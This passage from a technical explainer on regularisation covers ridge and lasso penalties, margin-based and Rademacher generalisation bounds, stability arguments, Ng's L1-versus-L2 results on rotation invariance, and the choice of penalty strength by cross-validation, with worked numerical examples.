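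The variance falls as soon as λ rises above zero, while the squared bias grows with λ² and is negligible at first. Some positive λ therefore always gives a lower error than the unpenalised fit, a theorem that *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020) credits to Hoerl and Kennard, who introduced ridge regression in 1970. The improvement may be small. In the example, the best λ is nσ² divided by the squared length of the true coefficient vector. If that squared length were 100 instead of 1, the best λ would be 0.5 and the error would fall only from 0.500 to 0.498. If it were 0.1, the best λ would be 500 and the error would fall to 0.083.

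A penalty also helps little when there is more data. With 5,000 examples and the original coefficients, the error is 0.0100 without a penalty and 0.0099 with the best ridge penalty. So a penalty matters when there are few examples per feature and the signal is weak, as we would expect from the fourth premise.

The example understates the usual benefit, because features in a random sample are never exactly uncorrelated. If the 50 features are independent and normally distributed, chance correlations make s² much smaller in some directions than in others. The expected error is then about 1.02 for the unpenalised fit and about 0.41 for ridge regression with λ = 50. In Hastie's simulation of a similar case, with 100 examples and 54 features, the unpenalised coefficients were "wild but unbiased", and the ridge coefficients were much closer to the true ones.

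### The effective number of parameters

The penalised model still has 50 coefficients, but they respond less to the training labels. Adding up the shrinkage factors gives the effective number of parameters, or effective degrees of freedom:

Σ sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + λ).

The effective number of parameters is 50 without a penalty and 33.3 at λ = 50. Kaufman and Rosset relate this number to the generalisation gap. For new labels at the same inputs, the expected squared error exceeds the expected training error by 2σ²/m times the effective number of parameters. In the example, λ = 50 reduces the gap from 1.00 to 0.67. The training error rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and the error on new labels, including noise, falls from 1.50 to 1.33.

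Other definitions of the effective number of parameters give different values for the same fit. *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) lists three, which all equal the actual number of parameters when there is no penalty. At λ = 50, they are 22.2, 33.3 and 44.4. The lowest measures the variance of the fit, the middle one determines the gap between training and test error, and the highest is used to correct estimates of the noise variance.

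Some fitting procedures can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. Hastie shows that dropout, which sets inputs to zero at random during training and scales up the rest, is equivalent on average to a ridge penalty in linear regression. In the example, dropping each feature a third of the time corresponds to λ = 50. Ordinary least squares also gives the ridge solution if we add one artificial example for each feature. Each added example has the value √λ for its feature, zero for the others and a target of zero.

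When we fix λ in ridge regression, a larger λ always narrows the gap between training and test error, because it lowers every shrinkage factor. Kaufman and Rosset found that more regularisation does not always narrow the gap when we fix the limit B instead, in ridge regression as well as the lasso.

They illustrate the reason with a toy case. The data are a single point in the plane, with height fixed at 2 and a horizontal position that varies at random between −1 and 1. Projecting the point onto a flat line segment from −1 to 1 reproduces its horizontal position exactly. Projecting it onto the unit disc, which contains the segment, gives a fit whose horizontal position is only about half the point's. The segment therefore follows the noise more closely than the disc, even though it is the smaller set, and has a gap of 0.33 against the disc's 0.16. However, they prove that if the noise is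 normal, linear regression with any convex limit on its coefficients has a gap no larger than the same regression without one.

### Why a size limit leaves the VC dimension unchanged

A linear classifier's decision depends only on the sign of θᵀx. Dividing every weight by 1,000 divides θᵀx by 1,000 and doesn't change its sign. So for any B > 0, the classifiers with weight vectors of length at most B include a scaled-down copy of every linear classifier. They shatter the same sets of points as the full set of linear classifiers, so their VC dimension is still n.

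The first three premises, which all work through the VC dimension, therefore cannot explain why a penalty helps.

A size limit restricts how quickly the score can change from one input to another. Suppose a model has one feature and an intercept, and two training examples with opposite labels lie at x = 0 and x = 0.01. A classifier with tiny weights can separate them, but its scores will be very close to zero. If we require a score of at least 1 for the positive example and at most −1 for the negative one, the score must change by at least 2 over a distance of 0.01. This takes a weight of magnitude at least 200, which a limit of B = 10 rules out.

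Log loss is similar in that it is low only when scores are far from zero on the correct side. Shrinking the weights reduces the penalty, but it also shrinks the scores, which raises the loss on correctly classified examples. A penalised fit therefore has to balance the two.

Doubling the weights doubles every margin, so a margin of 1 is meaningful only once we fix the scale of the weights. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies the relevant quantity as the ratio of the limit on the weights' size to the margin.

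### Shattering at a margin

Peter Bartlett applied this idea to neural networks. The conclusion of his journal paper, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998), is its subtitle, "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension.

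A class of real-valued functions shatters the points x₁, …, x_d at margin γ if there are reference levels r₁, …, r_d such that, for every assignment of signs to the points, some function in the class is at least γ above rᵢ at each xᵢ with a positive sign and at least γ below rᵢ at each xᵢ with a negative sign. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters at margin γ. It never increases as γ increases.

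A short argument bounds it for linear functions. From here on, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and R is the maximum length of any input. The argument assumes that all reference levels are zero.

1. If the class shatters d points at margin γ, then for every choice of signs bᵢ = ±1 some θ has bᵢθᵀxᵢ ≥ γ for all i. Adding these up gives θᵀ(Σbᵢxᵢ) ≥ dγ. Since θ has length at most B, the vector Σbᵢxᵢ must have length at least dγ/B.
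2. If coin tosses decide the signs, the cross terms cancel on average, so the average squared length of Σbᵢxᵢ is at most dR². Some choice of signs therefore gives a length of at most R√d.
3. Together these require dγ/B ≤ R√d, which means d ≤ (BR/γ)².

The same bound holds for any reference levels. With inputs of length at most 1, B = 10 and γ = 1, the class shatters at most 100 points at that margin, whether there are a thousand features or a billion. The dimension also never exceeds n, so the size limit lowers the bound only when BR/γ is less than √n.

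Bartlett proved that, with high probability, every function in the class has a misclassification rate no higher than the sum of two terms. The first is the share of training examples that the function misclassifies or scores within γ of zero. The second is of order √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the fat-shattering dimension at γ/16. The constants are far too large for the bound to be useful in planning how many examples to collect. With B = 10, inputs of length 1, γ = 1 and more than 25,600 features, the second term falls to 10% only at about 3.6 billion examples.

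For linear classifiers, later work found the right rate. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, consider weights of length 1 and inputs of length at most 1. If a classifier has a margin of at least γ on every training example, they show that its error is at most of order

ln(eγ²m) / (γ²m) + ln(e/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. This has the same form as the VC bound, with 1/γ² in place of the VC dimension, and n does not appear. It matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor. They also cover classifiers that have smaller margins on some of the training examples.

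These results are consistent with the earlier worst-case lower bound, which also holds for regularised models. If the shattered points in its proof are the n unit vectors, reaching a margin of γ on all of them requires weights of length γ√n. Then (BR/γ)² equals n, and the margin bound is no improvement.

### Large networks with small weights

Bartlett's main result concerns networks of sigmoid units. A two-layer network with unlimited hidden units has infinite VC dimension. But if the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every margin γ. If the inputs are also bounded, this dimension is at most of order A⁶ log(n)/γ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units, and it depends on the number of input features, n, only through a logarithm.

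Training on squared error tends to produce the margins the theorem requires. With labels of +1 and −1, if the average squared error is 0.05, at most 20% of the training examples can have a score on the wrong side of zero or within 0.5 of it. Bartlett concluded that a network with many more weights than examples could generalise if the weights were small, and took this as support for weight decay and early stopping.

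The explanation weakens quickly with depth. In the bound for L layers, A is raised to the power L(L + 1), which is 6 for two layers and 110 for ten. Such a bound is informative only if the weights are extremely small. A later section discusses how bounds of this kind fail for modern networks.

### How well a class can fit coin tosses

Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of a class of functions on the actual training inputs. To compute it, we replace the labels with coin tosses σᵢ = ±1, find the maximum of (1/m)Σσᵢf(xᵢ) over the functions f in the class, and average that maximum over all possible tosses. A class has high Rademacher complexity if its functions can give the inputs large scores whose signs match random labels.

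For linear functions, the quantity to maximise is θᵀz, where z = (1/m)Σσᵢxᵢ. With an L2 limit, the best θ points in the same direction as z, and the maximum is B times the length of z. By the same cancellation of cross terms as before, that length is at most R/√m on average, so

complexity with an L2 limit ≤ BR/√m.

With an L1 limit, the sum of the absolute weights is at most B, and the best choice puts the whole allowance on the coordinate of z that is largest in absolute value. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, this coordinate is at most √(2 ln(2n)/m) on average, so

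complexity with an L1 limit ≤ B √(2 ln(2n)/m).

This is nearly the formula for the strongest chance correlation among n irrelevant features. Under an L1 limit, a model can fit the strongest chance correlation, while under an L2 limit it can add up many weak ones.

In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked both bounds by computer in the proof language Lean. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) gives lower bounds that match them up to constants.

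If B = 10, m = 10,000 and n = 1,000, and every feature lies between −1 and 1, an input vector can have length up to √1,000 ≈ 31.6. The L2 bound is then 10 × 31.6/100 ≈ 3.2, and the L1 bound is about 0.39. With a million features, the L2 bound would be 100 and the L1 bound about 0.54.

The comparison favours L1 partly because B limits the sum of the absolute weights under L1 but the length of the weight vector under L2. With B = 10, a single weight of 10 exactly reaches both limits. A vector of 1,000 equal weights can also have length 10, but its absolute values add up to 316, and with B = 316 the L1 bound would be about 12. So L1 has the advantage when a few features have most of the total weight, which the next section examines with proofs and experiments.

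Bandeira and colleagues turn complexity into a guarantee about errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier within the L2 limit has a misclassification rate of at most

(average margin loss on the training set) + 2BR/(γ√m) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The margin loss of an example is 1 if the score is on the wrong side, falls steadily to 0 as the score approaches γ on the right side, and stays at 0 beyond that. The same approach works for log loss, because log loss never changes by more than the score does. A limit on parameter size therefore controls the gap in log loss, which logistic regression minimises, even though it does not change the VC dimension.

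With γ = 1 in the numerical example, the middle term is 6.3, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 40 million examples. The corresponding L1 term is 0.78 and would need about 610,000 examples to reach 0.1. Here (BR/γ)² is 100,000, a hundred times the number of features, so a guarantee based on the number of features is better than one based on this L2 limit.

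The L2 bound becomes useful when inputs stay short as features are added. If every input had length 1, the bound would be 0.1 for any number of features, instead of 3.2. Ng makes the same point about support vector machines, whose generalisation depends on the size of the margin relative to the distances between inputs. Irrelevant features increase those distances without changing the margin.

### How much one example can change the fit

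The fitting procedure can also explain why a penalty reduces overfitting, without any measure of the class of functions. Overfitting requires the fit to respond strongly to individual training examples, and a penalty limits that response. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) derived generalisation bounds from this idea in *Stability and Generalization*.

One form of regularised logistic regression minimises the average log loss plus λ times the squared length of θ. (The earlier form used the sum of the losses, so the same penalty has strength λm there.) If we replace one training example and refit the model, θ changes by a vector of length Δ.

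1. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards, so moving a distance Δ from its minimum raises it by at least λΔ². This holds for the old objective at the new fit and for the new objective at the old fit, which gives at least 2λΔ² in total.
2. The two objectives differ in only one example, which has a weight of 1/m. Moving a distance Δ changes the log loss on any example by at most RΔ, so the total in the first step is at most 2RΔ/m.
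3. It follows that Δ ≤ R/(λm), and the loss on any example changes by at most R²/(λm).

The average generalisation gap is no larger than this last figure. A training example differs from a new one only in that the model was fitted to it, so the expected gap equals the expected change in an example's loss when we swap it out of the training set. With R = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the gap in log loss is at most 0.01 on average. *Stability of Tikhonov Regularization*, a set of lecture notes by Rakhlin, gives the same 1/m rate for a wider family of squared penalties.

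A small gap is not enough, since a model with all its weights at zero has no gap but cannot tell the classes apart. Suppose some classifier with weights of length B predicts well. The penalised fit's expected loss exceeds that classifier's loss by at most λB² + R²/(λm), where the first term comes from the penalty. The sum is smallest at λ = R/(B√m), where it equals 2BR/√m. This is twice the Rademacher bound for L2, so two quite different arguments give the same rate.

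The stability argument shares the weakness of that bound, since R² grows with the number of features when each feature has a fixed scale. Its guarantee disappears as λ approaches zero. It also needs a convex loss, so it does not apply to neural networks, where replacing one example could lead training to a quite different minimum.

### A penalty as a prior

In the Bayesian reading, a penalty expresses what we believed about the parameters before seeing the data. Suppose each true coefficient comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ². Bandeira and colleagues show that the most probable coefficients given the data are those of ridge regression with

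λ = σ²/τ².

In the ridge example, the squares of the 50 coefficients sum to 1, so they average 0.02. Setting τ² = 0.02 and σ² = 1 gives λ = 50, which is the best value in the table. Along each direction, the signal has variance s²τ² = 2 and the noise has variance 1, so the fraction of the coefficient that ridge regression keeps, two thirds, equals the signal's share of the total variance. An L1 penalty corresponds in the same way to a Laplace prior. Hastie explains that this prior puts more of its probability close to zero and has wider tails than a normal prior with the same variance.

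This interpretation gives λ a meaning, but the penalty's benefit depends on the prior being roughly right. If τ² were 0.002, ten times too small, λ would be 500 and the error in the example would be 0.71, worse than with no penalty. A normal prior also fits Ng's artificial problem badly, because one weight is 10 and the other 999 are zero. A normal prior with the same average squared weight has a standard deviation of 0.32, which puts the nonzero weight about 32 standard deviations from the mean.

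Using a penalty also does not require believing the matching prior. An L1 fit can set many weights to exactly zero, yet the matching Laplace prior gives each weight zero probability of being exactly zero. Ridge regression reduces error in the example because of the balance between bias and variance, whether or not the coefficients came from a normal distribution.

### When small parameters do not mean a simple function

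In all these arguments, the length of θ serves as a measure of how strongly the function responds to its inputs. But the rescaling of ReLU units described earlier changes the sizes of the weights without changing the function, so the same function can have parameter vectors of different lengths. For example, if a unit has incoming weights of length 10, an outgoing weight of 0.1 and no bias, the squared weights add up to 100.01. Rescaling so that both lengths are 1 reduces the sum to 2.

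An L2 penalty favours the balanced version because, for a fixed product of two numbers, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal in magnitude. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the penalty therefore reflects these products, which affect the function. If a network was trained without a penalty, or its training stopped early, its weights may not be balanced, so their raw size can be misleading.

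Shrinking the weights can also shrink a network's scores without making the classifier any less complex. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, halving every weight reduces the sum of squared weights to a quarter and divides every score by 1,024, but all the decisions stay the same.

Even in a linear model, the size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. A weight of 2 per metre is the same as 0.002 per millimetre, and switching to millimetres reduces its squared penalty by a factor of a million. The change of units therefore alters the predictions of a penalised fit, though not those of an unpenalised one. In the ridge example, recording one feature in units ten times larger would reduce its s² from 100 to 1. At λ = 50, the fit would keep 2% of that feature's coefficient instead of 67%, however relevant the feature is. Rescaling every feature to unit variance before fitting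 removes this dependence on units, but it assumes that a change of one standard deviation is equally likely to matter for every feature.

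## Choosing the penalty: squares or absolute values, and how strong

L2 and L1 penalties both keep parameters small, but in different ways. On some problems, the choice between them matters more than whether to use a penalty at all. Ng's 2004 paper is mainly about this difference.

### Shrinking by a factor or by a fixed amount

The earlier ridge example had 100 training examples, 50 exactly uncorrelated features and a true coefficient vector of length 1. At the best penalty strength, ridge regression multiplied every coefficient by two thirds.

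With the same features, an L1 penalty reduces the absolute value of each coefficient by a fixed amount, or to zero if it is smaller than that amount. This happens because the L1 penalty falls by the same amount for each unit of shrinkage, however small the coefficient is. The L2 penalty barely falls when a coefficient close to zero shrinks further, so it rarely sets one to exactly zero.

The table gives the expected squared prediction error above the noise floor, using the best strength for each penalty.

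| True coefficients | No penalty | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One equal to 1, the other 49 zero | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.052 |
| All 50 of equal size | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.452 |

The L2 error is the same in both rows because it depends only on the length of the coefficient vector. The L1 penalty does far better than L2 when one feature matters and clearly worse when all 50 matter equally. The best amount to subtract falls from 0.17 in the first row to 0.035 in the second.

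### Ng's upper bound for L1

Ng proved a similar advantage for logistic regression when few features are relevant. The inputs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose some weight vector θ* predicts well using only r features, with no weight larger than K in absolute value. The procedure sets aside a fixed share of the data and fits the model to the rest under the limits B = 0, 1, 2, 4, …, C on the sum of absolute weights, where C is at least rK. It then keeps the fit with the lowest loss on the data set aside. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected log loss of this fit is within ε of that of θ* if the number of examples, m, is of order

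log n × (a polynomial in r, K, C, 1/ε and log(1/δ)).

The proof replaces the infinitely many weight vectors allowed by a limit B with a finite list, called a cover, that represents them closely enough.

1. The absolute weights of θ* add up to at most rK. One of the limits tried is between rK and 2rK, and θ* satisfies it. Call this limit B.
2. Any score allowed by this limit is a weighted average of 2n + 1 simple functions: Bxⱼ and −Bxⱼ for each feature j, and zero. If we draw k of these functions at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in the average, the mean of the k functions has an expected squared distance from the score of at most B²/k. So some choice of k functions comes within B/√k of the score, in root mean square over the training examples. There are at most (2n + 1)ᵏ such choices.
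3. Log loss never changes by more than the score does, so a list that covers the scores also covers the losses. An inequality due to David Pollard then bounds the probability that any allowed weight vector has a training loss more than ε away from its expected loss. With m₁ examples for fitting, this probability is at most 8(2n + 1)ᵏ exp(−m₁ε²/(512(B + 1)²)), where k is 64B²/ε², rounded up.
4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m₁ turns (2n + 1)ᵏ into k ln(2n + 1), so the number of examples grows with the logarithm of n.
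5. When every training loss is within ε of the expected loss, the fit with the lowest training loss has an expected loss within 2ε of that of θ*. Choosing among the limits on the held-out data adds at most another ε, and the number of examples this takes does not depend on n. Replacing ε by ε/3 throughout gives the theorem.

(Ng's printed version of the bound in step 3 misplaces the exponent k, but the corrected version leads to the same conclusion.)

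The theorem's constants are so large that, for B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 30 trillion examples for 1,000 features and 57 trillion for a million. The theorem is useful for the growth rate, since multiplying the number of features by a thousand less than doubles the number of examples required. The Rademacher bound for L1 has the same logarithmic dependence on the number of features and much smaller constants.

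### Why rotation raises the requirement

Ng's second theorem concerns learners whose predictions stay the same if we rotate all the training and test inputs in the same way. L2-penalised logistic regression has this property. If M is a rotation, then (Mθ)ᵀ(Mx) = θᵀx, and Mθ has the same length as θ. Rotating the data therefore rotates the fitted weights and leaves every prediction unchanged. This argument fails for an L1 penalty, because rotating the weights can change the sum of their absolute values. For example, that sum is 1 for the weights (1, 0), but rotating them by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum to about 1.41.

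Many other methods are rotation-invariant, including unregularised logistic regression, the perceptron, support vector machines with the usual kernels, and fully connected neural networks trained by ordinary gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights. Naive Bayes and decision trees that split on one feature at a time are not rotation-invariant.

By the theorem, for any rotation-invariant learner, any ε below 1/8 and any δ below 1/100, there is a problem in which the label is 1 exactly when the first feature exceeds some threshold, yet the learner needs at least order n/ε examples to reach an error of ε with probability 1 − δ.

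1. Linear classifiers with n features and an intercept have VC dimension n + 1. By the worst-case lower bound described earlier, there is an input distribution and a linear target on which this learner needs order n/ε examples.
2. The target assigns label 1 when θ*ᵀx ≥ β for some threshold β. We can rescale θ* to length 1 without changing any label.
3. Choose a rotation M whose first row is θ*. The first coordinate of Mx is then θ*ᵀx, so in the rotated problem the label depends on the first feature alone.
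4. The learner makes the same predictions on the rotated problem as on the original one, so it needs just as many examples.

When there are many features, a learner that looks for the best threshold on any single feature needs far fewer examples than a rotation-invariant learner. By the ghost-sample argument, it reaches 10% error with 99% confidence from about 560 examples with 1,000 features, and from about 760 with a million. The lower bound for a rotation-invariant learner with a million features is about 312,500 examples.

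### Ng's experiments

Ng compared the two penalties on three artificial problems. The first was the running example with one relevant feature. In the second, three features were relevant, each with a weight of about 5.8. In the third, every feature was relevant, but each weight was half the one before, starting from about 8.7. The weight vector had length 10 in all three, so the lowest possible error was the same. Ng ran each problem with 100 and with 200 examples, each time holding out 30% of the examples to choose the penalty's strength.

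With 100 examples and one relevant feature, the misclassification rate of the L1 fit stayed very low up to 1,000 features, while that of the L2 fit rose quickly towards 50% as irrelevant features were added. L1 also tolerated irrelevant features much better than L2 when Ng used three relevant features, used 200 examples, or measured log loss instead of misclassification.

L1 was also clearly better on the third problem once n was large, even though no weight is zero. The first two weights account for 94% of the squared length of the weight vector, so a model using very few features is still nearly right.

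### Is the lower bound only a worst case?

Ng's theorem guarantees only one hard problem for each learner, and that problem could be unusual. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the hard problem also depends on the learner, so changing the learning rate or the penalty strength might make it easy.

They removed this limitation with a single task that is hard for every rotation-invariant learner. The inputs are normally distributed, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first half of the features add up to more than those of the second half. Rotation-invariant learners need order n² examples to get below a certain fixed error, while the number a suitable convolutional network needs does not grow with n. Rotating a sum of squares produces products of different features, so a rotation-invariant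 learner must in effect handle every pair. In a related regression task with 100 features, a rotation-invariant learner needs at least 2,574 examples to halve the squared error, and a convolutional network needs at most 100.

In *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020) studied a problem with a single relevant feature, using inputs made of +1s and −1s, all at right angles to one another. A rotation leaves each input with only one nonzero coordinate, so the examples a learner has seen carry no information about the others. The paper proves that after m examples with n features, any neural network with a fully connected first layer, trained by gradient descent from a rotation-invariant start, has an expected squared error of at least 1 − m/(n − 1). Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 1,024 features, at least about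 half of that error remains after 512 examples.

An alternative is a "spindly" network, which replaces each weight θᵢ with a product of two parameters, uᵢvᵢ, and trains both by gradient descent. Each step changes θᵢ roughly in proportion to its current size. If all the weights start small, a relevant weight grows faster and faster while the irrelevant ones stay close to zero. The network's error is about (log n)/m, even though its objective has no penalty.

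These bounds are uninformative once there are as many examples as features. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* that the disadvantage still persists when labels are noisy. Their argument starts with inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction, so a rotation-invariant learner has the same error whichever direction determines the label. Its error on a problem with one relevant feature therefore equals its average error over all directions, which can't be lower than the error of the best possible method when the direction is chosen at random.

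This argument applies directly to Ng's experiment if the features were independent standard normal variables. Aubin and colleagues give a formula for the lowest error any method can achieve when the true direction is random and the labels have no noise. With 1,000 features, that error is about 43% for the 70 examples Ng used for fitting and about 40% for 140 examples. So no choice of λ could have given the L2 fit a low error, and the objection that the bound is a worst case does not hold for this problem.

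For linear regression with exactly uncorrelated features, a true coefficient vector of length 1 and noise variance σ², Warmuth and colleagues proved that the error of a rotation-invariant learner above the noise floor is at least

((n − 1)/n) · σ² / (σ² + m/n).

In the example with 50 features and 100 examples, the lower bound is 0.327, and ridge regression achieved 0.333. Ridge regression is almost the best rotation-invariant method here, so only a method without that symmetry could do much better. With 1,024 features and 100 noisy examples per feature, the lower bound is 0.0099, while a learning rule closely related to the spindly network achieves at most 0.0010 with 95% probability.

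This result depends on the inputs looking the same from every direction. If the relevant feature varies twice as much as the others, a rotation-invariant method can find it by looking for the direction of greatest variation in the data. Real features do not meet this assumption, so Warmuth and colleagues also tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. A fully connected network and a version with a spindly first layer both classified 85% of test images correctly. When the researchers added as many noise pixels as there were real ones, the spindly version still reached 85%, but the ordinary one reached only 71%.

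*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to logistic regression with more examples than features. If r features matter, any rotation-invariant learner has an expected log loss at least of order (n − 1)/m above the minimum. Unpenalised maximum likelihood already achieves order n/m, so in this setting an L2 penalty or early stopping can improve only the constant factor. The paper gives a rate of order r log(n)/m for a spindly model stopped at the right time. The gap comes entirely from the randomness of the labels, since ordinary fitting would recover the exact weights if it were given the true probabilities instead of sampled labels.

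The upper half of this comparison is less secure than the lower half. The bound for the spindly model includes a term of about 0.004 in log loss that does not shrink as m grows. With 50 features, five of them relevant, the theorem also requires at least about 230,000 examples for 95% confidence, but the experiment used 1,000. The spindly model still had the lower validation error in that experiment.

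Convolutional networks are not rotation-invariant, and neither are fully connected networks trained with Adam or AdaGrad, two popular methods that adjust the step size separately for each parameter. But lacking this symmetry does not guarantee an advantage on sparse problems. In the linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed, AdaGrad and Adam moved away from sparse solutions and fitted the noise before the signal.

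### When squares are the better choice

An L2 penalty suits problems in which many features each matter a little, as in the second row of the table. Aubin and colleagues provide stronger evidence for this in classification. In their model, the true weights come from a normal distribution, so nearly every feature contributes. Logistic regression with the best L2 penalty came extremely close to the lowest achievable error, which leaves L1 almost no room to do better. Ng's upper bound is consistent with this, because it grows with a power of r and loses its advantage when r is close to n.

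Correlated features cause a different problem for L1. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and sample correlations of 0.50 and 0.49 with the outcome. At a moderate strength, the lasso gives them weights of 0.40 and 0, while ridge regression gives them 0.28 and 0.19. If another sample reversed the two correlations with the outcome, the lasso would drop the first feature and keep the second. Because the features are nearly identical, the switch would hardly affect predictions, but would mislead anyone who took the selected features to be the important ones.

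Support vector machines are rotation-invariant and often work well with very many features, which does not contradict Ng's theorem. Irrelevant features hurt them by spreading the inputs out without widening the margin. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, two inputs are typically about 45 apart, compared with about 1 for a single feature. High-dimensional inputs whose features mostly repeat or reinforce one another do not have this problem.

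The better penalty depends on how the true weights are distributed. This is usually unknown, so one can fit a model with each penalty and compare the two on held-out data, as when choosing λ.

### Choosing the strength on held-out data

We cannot use training error to choose λ, because it is always lowest with no penalty. The hold-out method fits the model to one part of the data at several penalty strengths and keeps the strength with the lowest error on the rest. Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small dataset. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts. At each strength, it fits the model to four parts and measures the error on the fifth, leaving out each part in turn. It chooses the strength with the lowest average error, then usually refits the model to all the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation does the same but leaves out one example at a time.

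Ng's procedure doubles the limit B at each step, so going up to 1,024 takes only 12 values. By the formula for a finite list of classifiers, about 1,200 held-out examples are enough to choose, with 95% confidence, a classifier whose error is within 10 percentage points of the best of the 12. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many features or parameters the model has.

In the smaller experiments, Ng had only 30 held-out examples for choosing the strength. If a model's true error is 10%, its error on 30 examples has a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points, so the choice between similar strengths was mostly luck. Ng reports very similar results when choosing the strength on the test data instead, which suggests that this noise did little harm there. The gap between L1 and L2 was far larger than the noise.

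The choice of strength also depends on the measure of error. Ng chose it by held-out log loss when the aim was a low log loss, and by held-out misclassification when the aim was few mistakes. Misclassification is a coarse measure because it changes only when a prediction crosses 50%, so many strengths can give the same error rate.

### The best strength in high dimensions

For normally distributed features, theorists can calculate how well a penalised fit will perform at each λ without held-out data. Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019), in *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, let m and n grow with m/n fixed and reduced the problem to six equations in six unknowns. The three equations of Sur and Candès that describe inflated weights are the special case with no penalty. The six equations also cover penalised fits in cases where maximum likelihood has no finite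 solution.

The result means that each fitted weight behaves as if we had multiplied the true weight by a constant, added normal noise, and then applied the penalty to that one number. L2 multiplies the number by a factor, and L1 moves it towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero, as in the table. Solving the equations for a range of λ shows which value gives the lowest error. The calculation requires knowing the signal strength and the distribution of the true weights, so it describes what ideal tuning could achieve and cannot replace cross-validation.

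Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions*, asked how much a better loss function could add to a well-chosen L2 penalty. For linear regression with normal noise, the answer is nothing, because least squares with the best λ already has the lowest error of any convex loss with this penalty. If the true coefficient vector has length 1, that error is

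½ (1 − σ² − m/n + √((1 + m/n + σ²)² − 4m/n)).

With 100 examples, 50 features and σ² = 1, this is 0.41, the figure given earlier for ridge regression on random features.

Taheri and colleagues found that when yes-or-no labels follow a logistic model, least squares with the best λ is close to optimal if the signal is weak, but becomes far from optimal as the signal gets stronger. The wrong loss can therefore leave a large avoidable error even when the penalty is chosen perfectly. Least squares also did poorly on Aubin and colleagues' noiseless labels, which fits this result.

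### Why λ is hardest to choose in small samples

All of these comparisons use the best λ, which an analyst has to estimate. In the ridge example, the best λ is 50 divided by the squared length of the true coefficient vector. If we know the noise variance, we can estimate this squared length by taking the squared length of the unpenalised coefficients and subtracting 0.5, the amount that noise adds on average.

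When the true value is 1, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.22, so typical values of λ lie between about 41 and 64. At any fixed λ in that range, the expected error is at most 0.338, compared with 0.333 at the best value, so estimating λ does almost no harm here.

When the signal is weaker and the true value is 0.1, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.12, larger than the value itself. The best λ is 500, with an error of 0.083. In about one sample in five, the estimate is negative, which implies an infinite penalty, so the model ignores every feature and has an error of 0.100. In about one sample in ten, the estimated λ is below 200. Any fixed λ that low gives a higher expected error than ignoring the features. The actual error in these samples is higher still, because they are the ones in which noise has inflated the coefficients most.

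So a penalty is least reliable when examples are few and the signal is weak, which is also when it can help most. An imprecise λ is a reason to distrust the resulting model, but not to prefer the unpenalised fit, whose expected error in this example is 0.500, far above any of these figures.

Cross-validation can also fail when the classes are perfectly separated. The unpenalised fit may predict the held-out examples almost perfectly, in which case a penalty doesn't improve the score and cross-validation can choose λ = 0. The coefficients then have no finite values, which is the problem the penalty was supposed to solve.

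Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020), in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, measured the effect in simulated medical data. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 27 settings, with 80, 200 or 500 patients and 7, 10 or 15 features. About 10% of patients had the outcome, so a dataset of 80 patients had about eight cases. Between 0.2% and 82.2% of the datasets were separable, depending on the setting.

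The study focused on the coefficient of one unevenly distributed yes-or-no feature that often caused the separation. Choosing λ by leave-one-out log loss gave large errors in this coefficient in some settings, and the errors grew as separation became more common. The 95% confidence intervals, which ignored the uncertainty in λ, contained the true value in only 26.6% of datasets in the worst setting. These problems were specific to the feature that caused the separation. For a second yes-or-no feature, the same tuning gave some of the most accurate estimates in the study, and the intervals contained the true value in at least 90.9% of datasets in every setting.

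In a real dataset of 79 patients with endometrial cancer, the choice of λ depended strongly on the criterion. Every patient with new blood-vessel growth had a high-grade tumour. In a model with three features, leave-one-out log loss gave λ = 1.55, misclassification gave 0.41 and squared error gave 0. In a model with the blood-vessel feature alone, log loss gave 0 and squared error gave 0.02. A penalty of 0.02 still left a coefficient of 7.51, so the feature multiplied the odds of a high-grade tumour by more than 1,800.

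This evidence is mainly about coefficients. Šinkovec and colleagues accept that the usual criteria may work well enough when the only aim is prediction. In their simulations, adding irrelevant features even improved tuning by log loss, because it led to a stronger penalty.

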